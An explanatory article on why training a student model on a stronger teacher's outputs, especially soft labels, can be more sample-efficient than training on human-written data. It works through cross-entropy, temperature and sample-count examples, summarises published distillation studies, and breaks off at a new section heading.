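# Why training on outputs from a stronger teacher is more sample-efficient than training on raw human data

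## What is being compared, and which samples are counted?

Most machine-learning models learn from examples that pair an input with the output the model should produce. For a language model, the input might be a mathematics question and the output a worked solution. These outputs can come from people or from another model. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted a small model that behaved like a large model or a group of models but was cheap enough to serve to many users. They also said that the student could often train on much less data than its teacher had needed.

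Sample efficiency describes how few examples a learner needs to reach a given performance. Whether a method is sample-efficient depends on which examples you count, and published comparisons count different ones.

### Four sources of targets

Suppose a small language model is being trained to answer questions such as "What is 17 × 24?" An unaided person can work out the answer, 408, and write it down with or without the steps. Each answer, label or decision that a person supplies counts as one human sample.

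A larger model can answer the same question, and thousands like it, without anyone writing a solution.

A model no larger than the student can also be a stronger teacher if it has help that the student won't have in use. The help may be privileged information, such as an answer key or a worked solution given to the teacher during training. It may instead be search, where the model writes, for example, 64 attempts and a checking program keeps those whose final answer is 408.

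The remaining source is an amplified overseer, a person (or a model of that person) who answers with the help of copies of the student model. To compute 17 × 24, the person might give 17 × 20 to one copy and 17 × 4 to another, then add their answers, 340 and 68. The student then learns to give the combined answer directly. The training scheme called iterated amplification repeats this cycle with the improved student.

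All four cases still involve human work. People wrote most of the text the larger model trained on, someone compiled the answer key, and the overseer spends time on every question.

### Labels and the distance between predictions

A hard label is a single target answer, such as 408. A soft label is the teacher's probability distribution over all possible answers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three answers are possible.

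| Answer | Hard label | Teacher's soft label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 398 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 418 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Training needs a number for how far the student is from the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For a target distribution p and a student's distribution q, it is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a),

summed over the possible answers a. With the hard label only the first row counts, and the cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.50, or 1 bit. With the soft label it is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 2, or 1.2 bits.

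A student that copied the teacher perfectly would still score 0.88 bits on the second measure, because the teacher is itself uncertain. Subtracting that floor leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)],

which here is about 0.32 bits and falls to zero when the two distributions match. The floor does not depend on the student, so minimising cross-entropy against a soft label and minimising this KL divergence amount to the same training. A hard label has no floor, and the two measures coincide at 1 bit.

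KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the student and teacher in the formula changes the result from 0.32 bits to 0.43. The swapped version, called reverse KL, weights each disagreement by how likely the student is to give that answer. It is usually used when the teacher scores text that the student wrote.

Hinton and colleagues also introduced a temperature, T, for adjusting soft labels. A network computes a raw score z for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is normally 1. Raising T to 2 would flatten the teacher's distribution in the table to roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, giving the wrong answers more weight in training.

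Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, so a 500-token solution supplies 500 targets. These are soft labels if the student receives the teacher's probabilities at every position, and hard labels if it receives only the finished text, as it would from a solution written by a person.

### Four quantities that "sample-efficient" can refer to

One might want to save human samples, teacher queries, training tokens, or total computation. Teacher queries are the number of times the teacher supplies a target or scores an attempt. Training tokens are the text the student processes during training, including repeats. Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole procedure.

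*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates computation using the rule of thumb that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it over D tokens takes about 2ND. An invented example uses this rule to show how the four quantities can differ. The student has 1 billion parameters, and every solution is 500 tokens long. In the first plan, people write 10,000 solutions. In the second, people supply only the final answers to 500 questions. A teacher with 30 billion parameters then writes 100 solutions to each question, and a program discards the half that end in a wrong answer.

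| Quantity | People write the solutions | A larger model writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Human samples | 10,000 solutions | 500 final answers |
| Teacher queries | 0 | 50,000 |
| Training tokens | 5 million | 12.5 million |
| Operations | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If both students end up equally good, the second plan uses 95 per cent fewer human samples and about 50 times as much computation. It reduces human effort even further, because a final answer takes far less writing than a full solution. But the table leaves out the teacher's training, which at a typical 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10²³ operations, tens of thousands of times all the computation in the second column.

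Published results diverge in the same way. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher scored a student's own attempts at mathematics problems. A student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 53.6 per cent accuracy after training on 8 hard problems and 53.7 per cent after training on the full set of 17,000. Training on a single problem raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 42.4 to as much as 51.7 per cent. But the single-problem and full-set runs all lasted 279 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight attempts per prompt. Using one problem therefore reduced the number of problems needed but not the number of attempts the teacher scored, which was roughly 143,000 per run.

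Computation can rise even when the student makes fewer attempts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared this kind of distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns only from whether its attempts were right. Both methods used the same problems, and neither had the student imitate solutions written by people. By their count, reinforcement learning uses 10 operations per student parameter for each token, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. With a student of 4 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, distillation therefore uses 104 billion operations per token, compared with 40 billion for reinforcement learning. The teacher's richer feedback did not make up for the extra computation. On programming problems, reinforcement learning reached 46.4 per cent accuracy after 0.6 × 10¹⁸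 operations, while distillation from the large teacher peaked at 28.7 per cent after 68.7 × 10¹⁸. Across the many set-ups they tested, distillation from a separately trained teacher did better only on mathematics, when the student made a single attempt per problem.

Liu and colleagues also report a 50-fold reduction in computation, but that figure leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. The teacher was the student itself after reinforcement learning, and the figure compares distilling it back into the original student with the reinforcement learning needed to reach the same accuracy. Since reinforcement learning had already produced a model that accurate, distillation only added to the total computation. The total did fall when they merged two such teachers, one for mathematics and one for programming, into one student. The whole procedure then used 42 per cent less computation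 than reinforcement learning on both subjects together.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the computation used in distillation into the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's data, and the teacher's own training. Their formula can include or leave out each of the last two. They fitted their formulas for performance to models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training on the data, up to a level of computation that grows with the size of the student. If the teacher has to be trained for just one student, ordinary training produces a better student for the same total computation.

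Saving human samples is still important. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) starts from settings where examples with checked answers are the scarce resource, and there it can make sense to use more computation to save them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 200 million tokens of web text. Five large models were trained on the same text and their predictions averaged, and a standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match the result.

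Even a count of human samples is ambiguous, because the teacher was trained on examples too. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's soft labels, and removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected the student's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. But the teacher had trained on the full set of 60,000 images, including the 3s. Those images add nothing to the count for someone who already has the teacher, but they belong in the total for someone starting from nothing.

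### The information puzzle

Suppose now that teacher and student have exactly the same dataset to draw on. It is then hard to see how the teacher could help at all. The difficulty has an exact form in a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts that one wants to learn, X a dataset that bears on them, and Y anything computed from X, with or without added randomness. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

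Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both answers to a true-or-false mathematics question are initially equally likely, and a person labels such questions correctly nine times in ten, the person's label carries about 0.53 bits of information about the correct answer, and nothing computed from that label alone can carry more.

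The outputs of a teacher trained only on X are a case of Y. Harutyunyan (2023) points out in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* that such a teacher's soft labels therefore add no information to the dataset, yet students usually perform better with them than with the original labels.

Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens of real text, had it generate more text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both. The best model of that size trained on the real text alone had a loss on unseen text (its average cross-entropy, where lower is better) of 3.57. Although the process added no new facts, the fresh model clearly outperformed its teacher. It reached a loss close to 3.43, the figure they had projected for ordinary training on the real text with an unlimited number of parameters.

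This doesn't violate the inequality, which limits what a dataset contains but not how much of it a learner with few examples and limited computing time will extract. In this sense, the rules of chess already contain everything there is to know about good play. Finzi and colleagues point out that the program AlphaZero started from those rules, used no human games, and ended with superhuman skill and megabytes of learned structure.

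There are five candidate explanations for a teacher's advantage. The first two apply only if the teacher's outputs draw on something besides the student's dataset, while the other three could apply even if the outputs derive from that dataset alone.

- The teacher has seen other data. A large model that labels 500 mathematics questions has trained on far more text than those questions.
- The teacher has extra information about each question, such as a worked solution. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) treats learning from soft labels and learning from such information within one framework.
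- The teacher has spent more computation, through search, longer training or the averaging of several models. Finzi and colleagues argue that, for a learner with limited computing power, computation can create usable information.
- The teacher can label new inputs, or the student's own attempts. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes earlier work in which a teacher trained on a small labelled dataset went on to label a large one. The student could learn more from the large set than from the small set directly.
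- The teacher's targets are easier to fit. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, measure how well a set of targets lines up with the patterns that a given student network learns readily, and find that soft labels can line up better than hard ones.

Several of these explanations may apply at once when a large model writes solutions to new questions, so the fact that students learn quickly from those solutions does not identify the cause. Experiments such as the one by Kim and colleagues, in which teacher and student had the same size and the same original data, leave far fewer possible explanations.

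## How much more does a full probability distribution teach than a single answer?

The extra numbers in a soft label could help a student even if its teacher had seen exactly the same data.

### What the wrong answers carry

Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers reveal a lot about how it generalises. A network that classifies a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Similarly, one handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. A student can use these probabilities to learn which 2s look like 3s, information that the label "2" alone doesn't contain.

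Probabilities this small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy, but raising the temperature makes them large enough to matter. At a temperature of 10, the 3 and the 7 in this example would get weights of about 0.25 and 0.13, relative to a weight of 1 for the correct answer. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and uses a temperature of 1 after training.

The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the student. If the student's raw score for answer i is zᵢ and its probability is qᵢ, and the teacher's are vᵢ and pᵢ, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

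(qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which at high temperatures is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²),

where N is the number of possible answers and both sets of scores average zero. So at high temperatures the student simply copies the teacher's raw scores, including those for very unlikely answers. The teacher's own training barely constrains those scores, and they may be mostly noise. A student with 300 or more units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but one with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes a separate temperature for each input, proportional to the teacher's highest raw score, so that labels for easy and difficult inputs are about equally soft.

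Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It made 146 test errors after training on hard labels alone and 74 after also matching the soft labels of a larger network, which made 67. They also trained a speech recogniser that classifies short slices of audio. With hard labels for all 700 million training examples, it classified 58.9 per cent of test slices correctly. With only 3 per cent of those examples, it peaked at 44.5 per cent on hard labels and then got rapidly worse as it overfitted, but settled at 57.0 per cent on soft labels.

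That last comparison overstates the benefit of training on probability distributions instead of single answers, because the teacher had trained on the full dataset, as had the teacher in the experiment with the missing 3s. A fairer test used ten networks with the same design and training data as the original recogniser. Their averaged predictions were right 61.1 per cent of the time, and a single network distilled from them reached 60.8 per cent, about 2 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

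### How many hard labels is one soft label worth?

Suppose an input is ambiguous, and the true probability that its label is A rather than B is 0.7. Each hard label is then a random draw that comes out as A seven times in ten. The share of As among n labels estimates the probability with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n),

which falls to 0.01 only when n reaches 2,100. One soft label from a teacher that knows the true probability gives the value at once. The saving depends on how ambiguous the input is. At a true probability of 0.5 the same precision takes 2,500 hard labels, but at 0.99 it takes only 99.

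In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) worked out the general case of S possible inputs and A possible labels. They measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A student that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 when the truth is 0.7 and 0.3 has an error of 0.1. Their results are minimax rates, which give the error of the best possible learning method on the worst possible problem. The sample counts below assume S = 1,000 and A = 10 and ignore constant factors.

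| What comes with each input | Error after n samples | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled label | √(SA/n) | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| The label and its probability | SA/n | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The probabilities of all labels | S/n | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With hard labels, the student has to average out random noise, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. If each label comes with its probability, the student gets that probability exactly from one sample and lacks only the probabilities of labels it hasn't yet seen for that input. With full soft labels, which give the probability of every label, seeing an input once is enough, and all the remaining error comes from inputs the student hasn't seen. In simulations of problems designed to be hard for each kind of label, the errors fell at the predicted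 rates. On easier problems, where no input was very rare, the error with full soft labels fell exponentially.

These cases correspond to different kinds of access to a language model. Zhao and Zhu note that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned only text, while an early interface for GPT-3 also returned the probability of each token in the text. Anyone can read the full distribution from a model with public weights, such as GPT-2.

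In the intermediate case, minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities avoids a bias in the more obvious method, which weights each label's cross-entropy by its probability. Likely labels already turn up more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice, and the student's predictions end up proportional to the squares of the true probabilities. In the example above, the student would learn 0.84 instead of 0.7, however much data it had.

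Hard labels do much better when the teacher is nearly certain. Zhao and Zhu also give a bound for this case, which up to constants is

√(ξSA/n) + S/n.

Here ξ is twice the largest probability, over all inputs, that the label drawn is not the teacher's most probable one. If ξ is close enough to zero, the first term becomes negligible and hard labels reach the same 1/n rate as soft ones. If the teacher is at least 99 per cent certain on every input, ξ is at most 0.02. In the example with 1,000 inputs and ten labels, reaching an error of 0.1 would then take about 37,000 hard labels instead of a million. It would still take 10,000 soft labels, so their advantage would shrink from a factor of 100 to about 4. Most of the gain from soft labels therefore comes from ambiguous inputs.

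The theory makes the strong assumptions that the teacher's probabilities are exactly right and that the student learns a separate entry for each input, with nothing carried over between inputs. Real networks generalise between inputs, which reduces the number of hard labels they need.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Why distillation helps*, make a similar argument that applies to any student. The quantity a student should minimise is its average loss over all inputs and all the labels they might have. Hard labels and exact soft labels both give unbiased estimates of it, but hard labels give noisier ones. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.8 when the truth is 0.7. A hard label produces a loss of 0.32 bits if it is A and 2.32 bits if it is B. The soft label produces the average, 0.92 bits, every time. Over a training set of N examples, hard labels add a variance of

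E[Var(loss | input)] / N,

and soft labels remove exactly this part. They don't remove the variation that comes from which inputs happen to be in the training set. The two kinds of label are equally noisy only if the true label is certain or the student's loss is the same for every label that could occur.

### When the teacher's probabilities are wrong

A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues show that the student then faces a trade-off between the teacher's error and the noise in hard labels. Labelling more inputs reduces the sampling noise, but the teacher's error remains. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.75 when the true value is 0.70, its error of 0.05 equals the standard error of an average over 84 hard labels. The student therefore does better, on average, to use the teacher's estimate when it has fewer than 84 labels and the labels when it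 has more.

This also explains how a less accurate teacher can be the better one. Take two inputs on which the true probability of A is 0.70 and 0.51. An overconfident teacher gives A a probability of 0.99 on both. It picks the more likely answer both times and would be right 60.5 per cent of the time. A second teacher gives A probabilities of 0.70 and 0.49, so it picks the less likely answer on the second input and would be right 59.5 per cent of the time. But its mean squared error from the true probabilities is 0.0002, compared with 0.157 for the overconfident teacher, and Menon and colleagues' bound depends on that error.

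They found this pattern in image classifiers. Deeper networks could be more accurate but worse calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers less closely, and better-calibrated teachers produced better students. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a teacher that gave every image the overall frequency of each category would be perfectly calibrated but would teach the student nothing about individual images. Raising the temperature can help an overconfident teacher by moving its labels closer to the true probabilities.

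Another remedy is to mix in the original hard labels. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) analyses a loss that gives weight ρ to the soft label and 1 − ρ to the correct hard label. At a temperature of 1, the student minimises this loss by giving the correct answer a probability of ρ times the teacher's probability plus 1 − ρ. If the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, equal weights raise the student's target to 0.6. When the hard label gets at least half the weight, no wrong answer can have a higher target than the correct one on a training example.

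Ji and Zhu also found that hard labels made the task harder to learn from few examples. In their experiments, a small share of hard labels helped when the teacher was imperfect, but stopped helping once the teacher was more accurate than the best student trained on hard labels. Hinton and colleagues likewise got their best results with much less weight on the hard labels than on the soft ones.

For language models, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that a blend of hard and soft labels works better than either alone. But a blend requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't release.

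### Are soft labels easier to fit?

Removing noise can't be the whole explanation. Phuong and Lampert, in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, point out that distillation also helps on problems whose original labels have no noise. They studied a simple case in which teacher and student are both linear classifiers. The teacher multiplies an input x, a list of d numbers, by a list of weights w, and converts the result into a probability p. Anyone who knows p can reverse the last step:

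log[p/(1 − p)] = w · x.

Each soft label therefore gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights. With 100 weights, 100 examples are almost always enough to recover the teacher exactly. A hard label gives only the sign of w · x, that is, which side of the boundary the input is on.

Phuong and Lampert prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this exact solution. With fewer than d examples, it finds the best approximation those examples allow. If a gap separates the two classes, the student's expected rate of disagreement with the teacher falls exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that both models are linear in the same inputs, that the labels are exact, and that training runs to convergence in infinitesimally small steps. The result also covers only agreement with the teacher, which may be wrong.

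Ji and Zhu extended the analysis to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models with a fixed set of features. They found that Phuong and Lampert's bound is useless for these networks because it allows the student to disagree with the teacher on every input. In their own experiments with a perfect teacher, disagreement fell fastest with purely soft labels. They attribute this to the student having to fit an abrupt jump between classes when trained on hard labels, whereas a teacher's scores change smoothly across the boundary.

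They measured how hard a task is to learn with a quantity they call data inefficiency,

I(n) = n [ln E‖Δₙ₊₁‖ − ln E‖Δₙ‖],

where ‖Δₙ‖ is the size of the total change in the student's weights after training on n examples. If a few examples are enough to learn the main pattern, further examples barely alter the weights and I(n) falls. This happened with soft labels. With hard labels I(n) stayed near 0.5, which means that the weights kept moving further from their starting point, roughly in proportion to √n. Soft labels from a teacher whose training had stopped early were easier still to learn, but had less detail near the boundary.

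Recent work on dataset distillation, which aims to create a few synthetic images that can replace a large training set, fits this account. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) compared hard and soft labels on the same synthetic images, and soft labels did as well or better at every dataset size. In *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026), labels from a teacher at the tenth pass through its training data worked better than labels from a fully trained teacher when there was one image per class, but the fully trained teacher did better with 10 or 50 images per class.

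Harutyunyan and colleagues measure the difficulty of a set of targets relative to a particular student. Let K be a table of how similarly the student network treats each pair of training examples, and let Y be the list of targets, scaled to run from −1 to 1. They define supervision complexity as

YᵀK⁻¹Y.

Suppose the student assigns two images a similarity of 0.8, on a scale where each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. If their hard labels put them in opposite classes, the targets are 1 and −1 and the complexity is 10. If a teacher instead gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of belonging to the positive class, the targets become 0.8 and −0.2 and the complexity falls to 2.6.

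In this bound, the student's error is at most the sum of the teacher's error, a penalty for predictions too close to the boundary, a term that grows with the complexity, and a small statistical term. A higher temperature lowers the complexity but also pushes the student's predictions towards the boundary, so the best temperature lies somewhere in between. The theory applies strictly to kernel methods, which use a fixed measure of similarity, and to neural networks only to the extent that they behave like kernel methods.

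The tests used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and a version of it with the categories merged into two groups. The student was a simple network and the teacher was a deeper one. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Student's training targets | 100 categories | 2 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 47.3 | 71.5 |
| Soft labels, temperature 1 | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Soft labels, temperature 4 | 59.9 | 73.6 |
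| Soft labels from successive stages of the teacher's training, temperature 4 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| (Teacher's own accuracy) | 72.0 | 77.9 |

Soft labels still helped when the task had only two categories, even though they then contain very little information about which categories resemble each other. Resemblance between wrong answers therefore can't account for the whole gain. The student did best when it trained first on the predictions of a barely trained teacher and later on those of a better-trained one. Early in the student's training, the fully trained teacher's predictions were about as complex for the student as random labels.

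Soft labels may also allow the student to be smaller, which is a separate benefit from needing fewer examples. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) study a network with one hidden layer and a dataset whose classes are separated by a margin γ. With soft labels, about 1/(γ²ε) hidden neurons are enough to bring the average classification error on the training data below ε. With hard labels, about 1/γ⁴ are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If γ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, that is 100,000 neurons compared with 100 million. Both figures are upper bounds on the number needed, so they don't prove that hard labels require the larger number. The result also assumes that the soft labels come from an infinitely wide teacher.

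Their experiments support the conclusion for very small students. The task was to tell handwritten digits above 4 from the rest. A student with four hidden neurons reached 88.84 per cent accuracy with hard labels and 95.62 per cent with soft labels. With eight neurons, the gap between the two was less than one percentage point.

### Faster learning or a better final model?

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a student learns faster from soft labels than from hard ones but reaches the same final solution with either. They study generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, in a setting where the teacher sees all the features of an input and the student sees only some. The student's path to the solution is less noisy with soft labels, and the difference grows with the variance of the labels.

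Suppose the true probability of 0.7 in the example is an average over two equally common kinds of input that the student can't tell apart. The teacher can, and correctly gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A single soft label no longer gives the student the average, because half the labels are 0.9 and half are 0.5. But soft labels still vary less than hard ones, with a variance around the average of 0.04 instead of 0.21. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes 400 soft labels or 2,100 hard ones, about five times as many.

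Needing fewer training steps means needing fewer examples if every step uses a new one. If the student instead goes through a fixed dataset repeatedly, and the teacher was fitted to that same dataset, full distributions and single answers lead to the same solution, so only computation is saved. Xie and colleagues connect this with the finding by Busbridge and colleagues that, given enough data, a distilled student does no better than one trained directly.

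The prediction was tested on language models by sorting web text by how uncertain a model was about each next token. On every subset, a small GPT-2 model needed fewer training steps with soft labels from a medium-sized GPT-2, and the reduction was largest on the text with the most uncertain next tokens.

The claim that the final solution is the same holds in models with a single best solution. Neural networks can settle on many solutions, and in Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments, students trained on soft labels ended up clearly more accurate. So the faster learning that Xie and colleagues describe is probably only part of the gain in neural networks.

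### When the teacher's single answer is enough

A hard label from a teacher can be much less noisy than one from a person. If people choose A 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote needs about 15 of their labels to pick A 95 per cent of the time. A teacher that has learned that A is more likely can answer A every time. Its label doesn't show the 70 per cent probability, but a student that only has to choose the best answer doesn't need it.

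In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) train small students on large amounts of unlabelled data. They first train a teacher, far larger than it needs to be, until it memorises its labelled examples. Such networks often generalise well despite memorising, a pattern called double descent because test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. The teacher then labels a larger set of new inputs for the student.

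Their theorem limits how much worse the student can be than the best possible classifier. The limit is the sum of three terms:

- an estimation error that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of newly labelled inputs
- an error from the student being too simple to match the teacher
- an error from the teacher's labels themselves.

For the last term, the teacher's labels can be inaccurate as long as they are close to some version of the true probabilities that keeps the same most likely answer and doesn't reduce its lead over any other answer. Rounding that answer's probability from 0.7 up to 1 meets this condition, so overconfidence is harmless here, although it does damage in Menon and colleagues' analysis.

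In the experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the teacher trained on about 256,000 images and then labelled about 1 million others. Small students trained on its hard labels outperformed networks of the same size trained on the original labels. The same happened with photographs of house numbers, where the teacher labelled about seven times as many images as it had trained on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the teacher labelled only about twice as many, and the students did no better. Soft labels from the same teachers still worked somewhat better than hard ones.

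### Soft labels from people

People can also provide soft labels, so researchers can test the value of these labels without a machine teacher. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected labels from many people for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set and used the share choosing each category as a soft label. Networks trained on these labels did better on new images that increasingly differed from the training set. They were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Some of the benefit of soft labels therefore doesn't depend on a machine producing them. But this method needs many human labels per image, so it doesn't save any human labelling.

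Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, instead asked each person to state probabilities. They collected 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images, about six per image. Networks trained on these labels matched the accuracy, robustness and calibration of those trained on Peterson and colleagues' labels, which required about 8.5 times as many annotators.

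That saving comes from the form of the label alone, but it is far smaller than the factor of 2,100 for a single ambiguous input and an exact teacher. This is probably because people's stated probabilities are rough estimates and most photographs have an obvious answer. The saving in working time is probably even smaller, since stating several probabilities takes longer than naming one category.

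## Why do model-written answers often train a model better than human-written ones, and is the strongest writer the best?

A student trained only on finished text gets hard labels whether a model or a person wrote that text. If the model's text still works better, the reason must be its content or wording.

### Human and model answers to the same questions

In an early direct comparison, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024, *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*) took five datasets with human-written solutions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new solutions to the same questions. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one set of answers at a time. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small dataset.

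GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the algebra questions come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. ECQA contains multiple-choice questions about common sense, with written explanations. MBPP and HumanEval contain short Python programming tasks. The training sets had 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and ECQA, 374 from MBPP and 82 from HumanEval. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

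| Student and dataset | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral, algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Mistral, ECQA | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Mistral, MBPP | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2, algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
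| Llama 2, ECQA | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama 2, MBPP | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2, HumanEval | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

On GSM8K, a thousand human solutions raised Mistral's accuracy by about 2 points, while a thousand of GPT-4's raised it by 18. Llama 2 gained much less from switching to GPT-4's answers. On the two programming datasets, Llama 2's scores differ by only one or two test problems, too few to count as a gain. The model-written answers also relied on some human work, since for ECQA GPT-4 received the correct choice and only had to write the explanation.

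Training on human answers damaged skills outside the training set more than training on GPT-4's answers did. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3 to 26.4 per cent after training on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3 after training on GPT-4's. Llama 2's GSM8K score fell from 35.0 to 13.2 per cent after training on human explanations from ECQA, but rose to 37.9 with GPT-4's explanations.

### Is it the extra detail?

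An obvious explanation is that models write out more steps. The human algebra solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's about 330. Ren and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to write longer solutions of its own, in explicit steps, and to expand the human solutions with more detail.

| Training answers for Mistral | Algebra: tokens | Algebra: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
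| GPT-4, answering directly | 329 | 30.2 | 180 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 452 | 23.9 | 283 | 57.4 |
| Human solutions, expanded by GPT-4 | 484 | 22.3 | 315 | 50.6 |

The longest answers did worst. Expanding the human solutions closed less than half of the gap with GPT-4's direct answers on GSM8K and less than a fifth on algebra. So detail probably helps up to a point, but it can't explain most of the difference.

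More recent results on long reasoning traces, the working that newer models write out before they answer, support the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut out the middle of each trace, removing about 20 per cent of all tokens. A student with 8 billion parameters averaged 67.5 per cent on three tests after training on the shortened traces, compared with 65.8 per cent after training on the complete ones. The next section discusses how much the steps themselves are worth.

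### The familiarity hypothesis

Ren and colleagues proposed instead that a student learns better from text that resembles what it would write itself. They measured this familiarity by perplexity. For a text of n tokens, to which the student gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, perplexity is

exp[−(1/n) Σ ln pₖ].

Suppose a student gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or about 3.2, which is roughly what it would be if every token were one of three equally likely options. Replacing the last token with one that the student gives a probability of 0.5 would lower the perplexity to about 1.8.

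Before any training, model-written answers had lower perplexity than human ones for both students, even when a different model had written them, perhaps because language models train on much of the same text. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3 per cent on algebra after training on the lower-perplexity versions and 23.1 per cent after training on the higher-perplexity ones. On GSM8K, the scores were 60.0 and 54.7 per cent. For Llama 2 on ECQA, the choice made almost no difference.

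This doesn't fully isolate familiarity, because a paraphrase to which a model assigns low probability may also be clumsier or harder to follow. Another of their experiments rules out a different explanation, that the benefit comes from GPT-4's greater ability. Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and a program discarded rewrites that ended in a wrong answer. Training on the 737 remaining GSM8K solutions gave 51.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.4 per cent for all 1,000 human originals. On algebra, only 240 rewrites remained. Training on them gave 19.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the human originals of the same 240.

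GPT-4 also corrected Mistral's own answers, changing as little as possible. After training on these corrected answers, Mistral scored 31.4 per cent on algebra and 56.2 per cent on GSM8K, close to its results with GPT-4's own solutions, although Mistral had written most of the text. The corrected answers were shorter too.

### Learning from wrong answers

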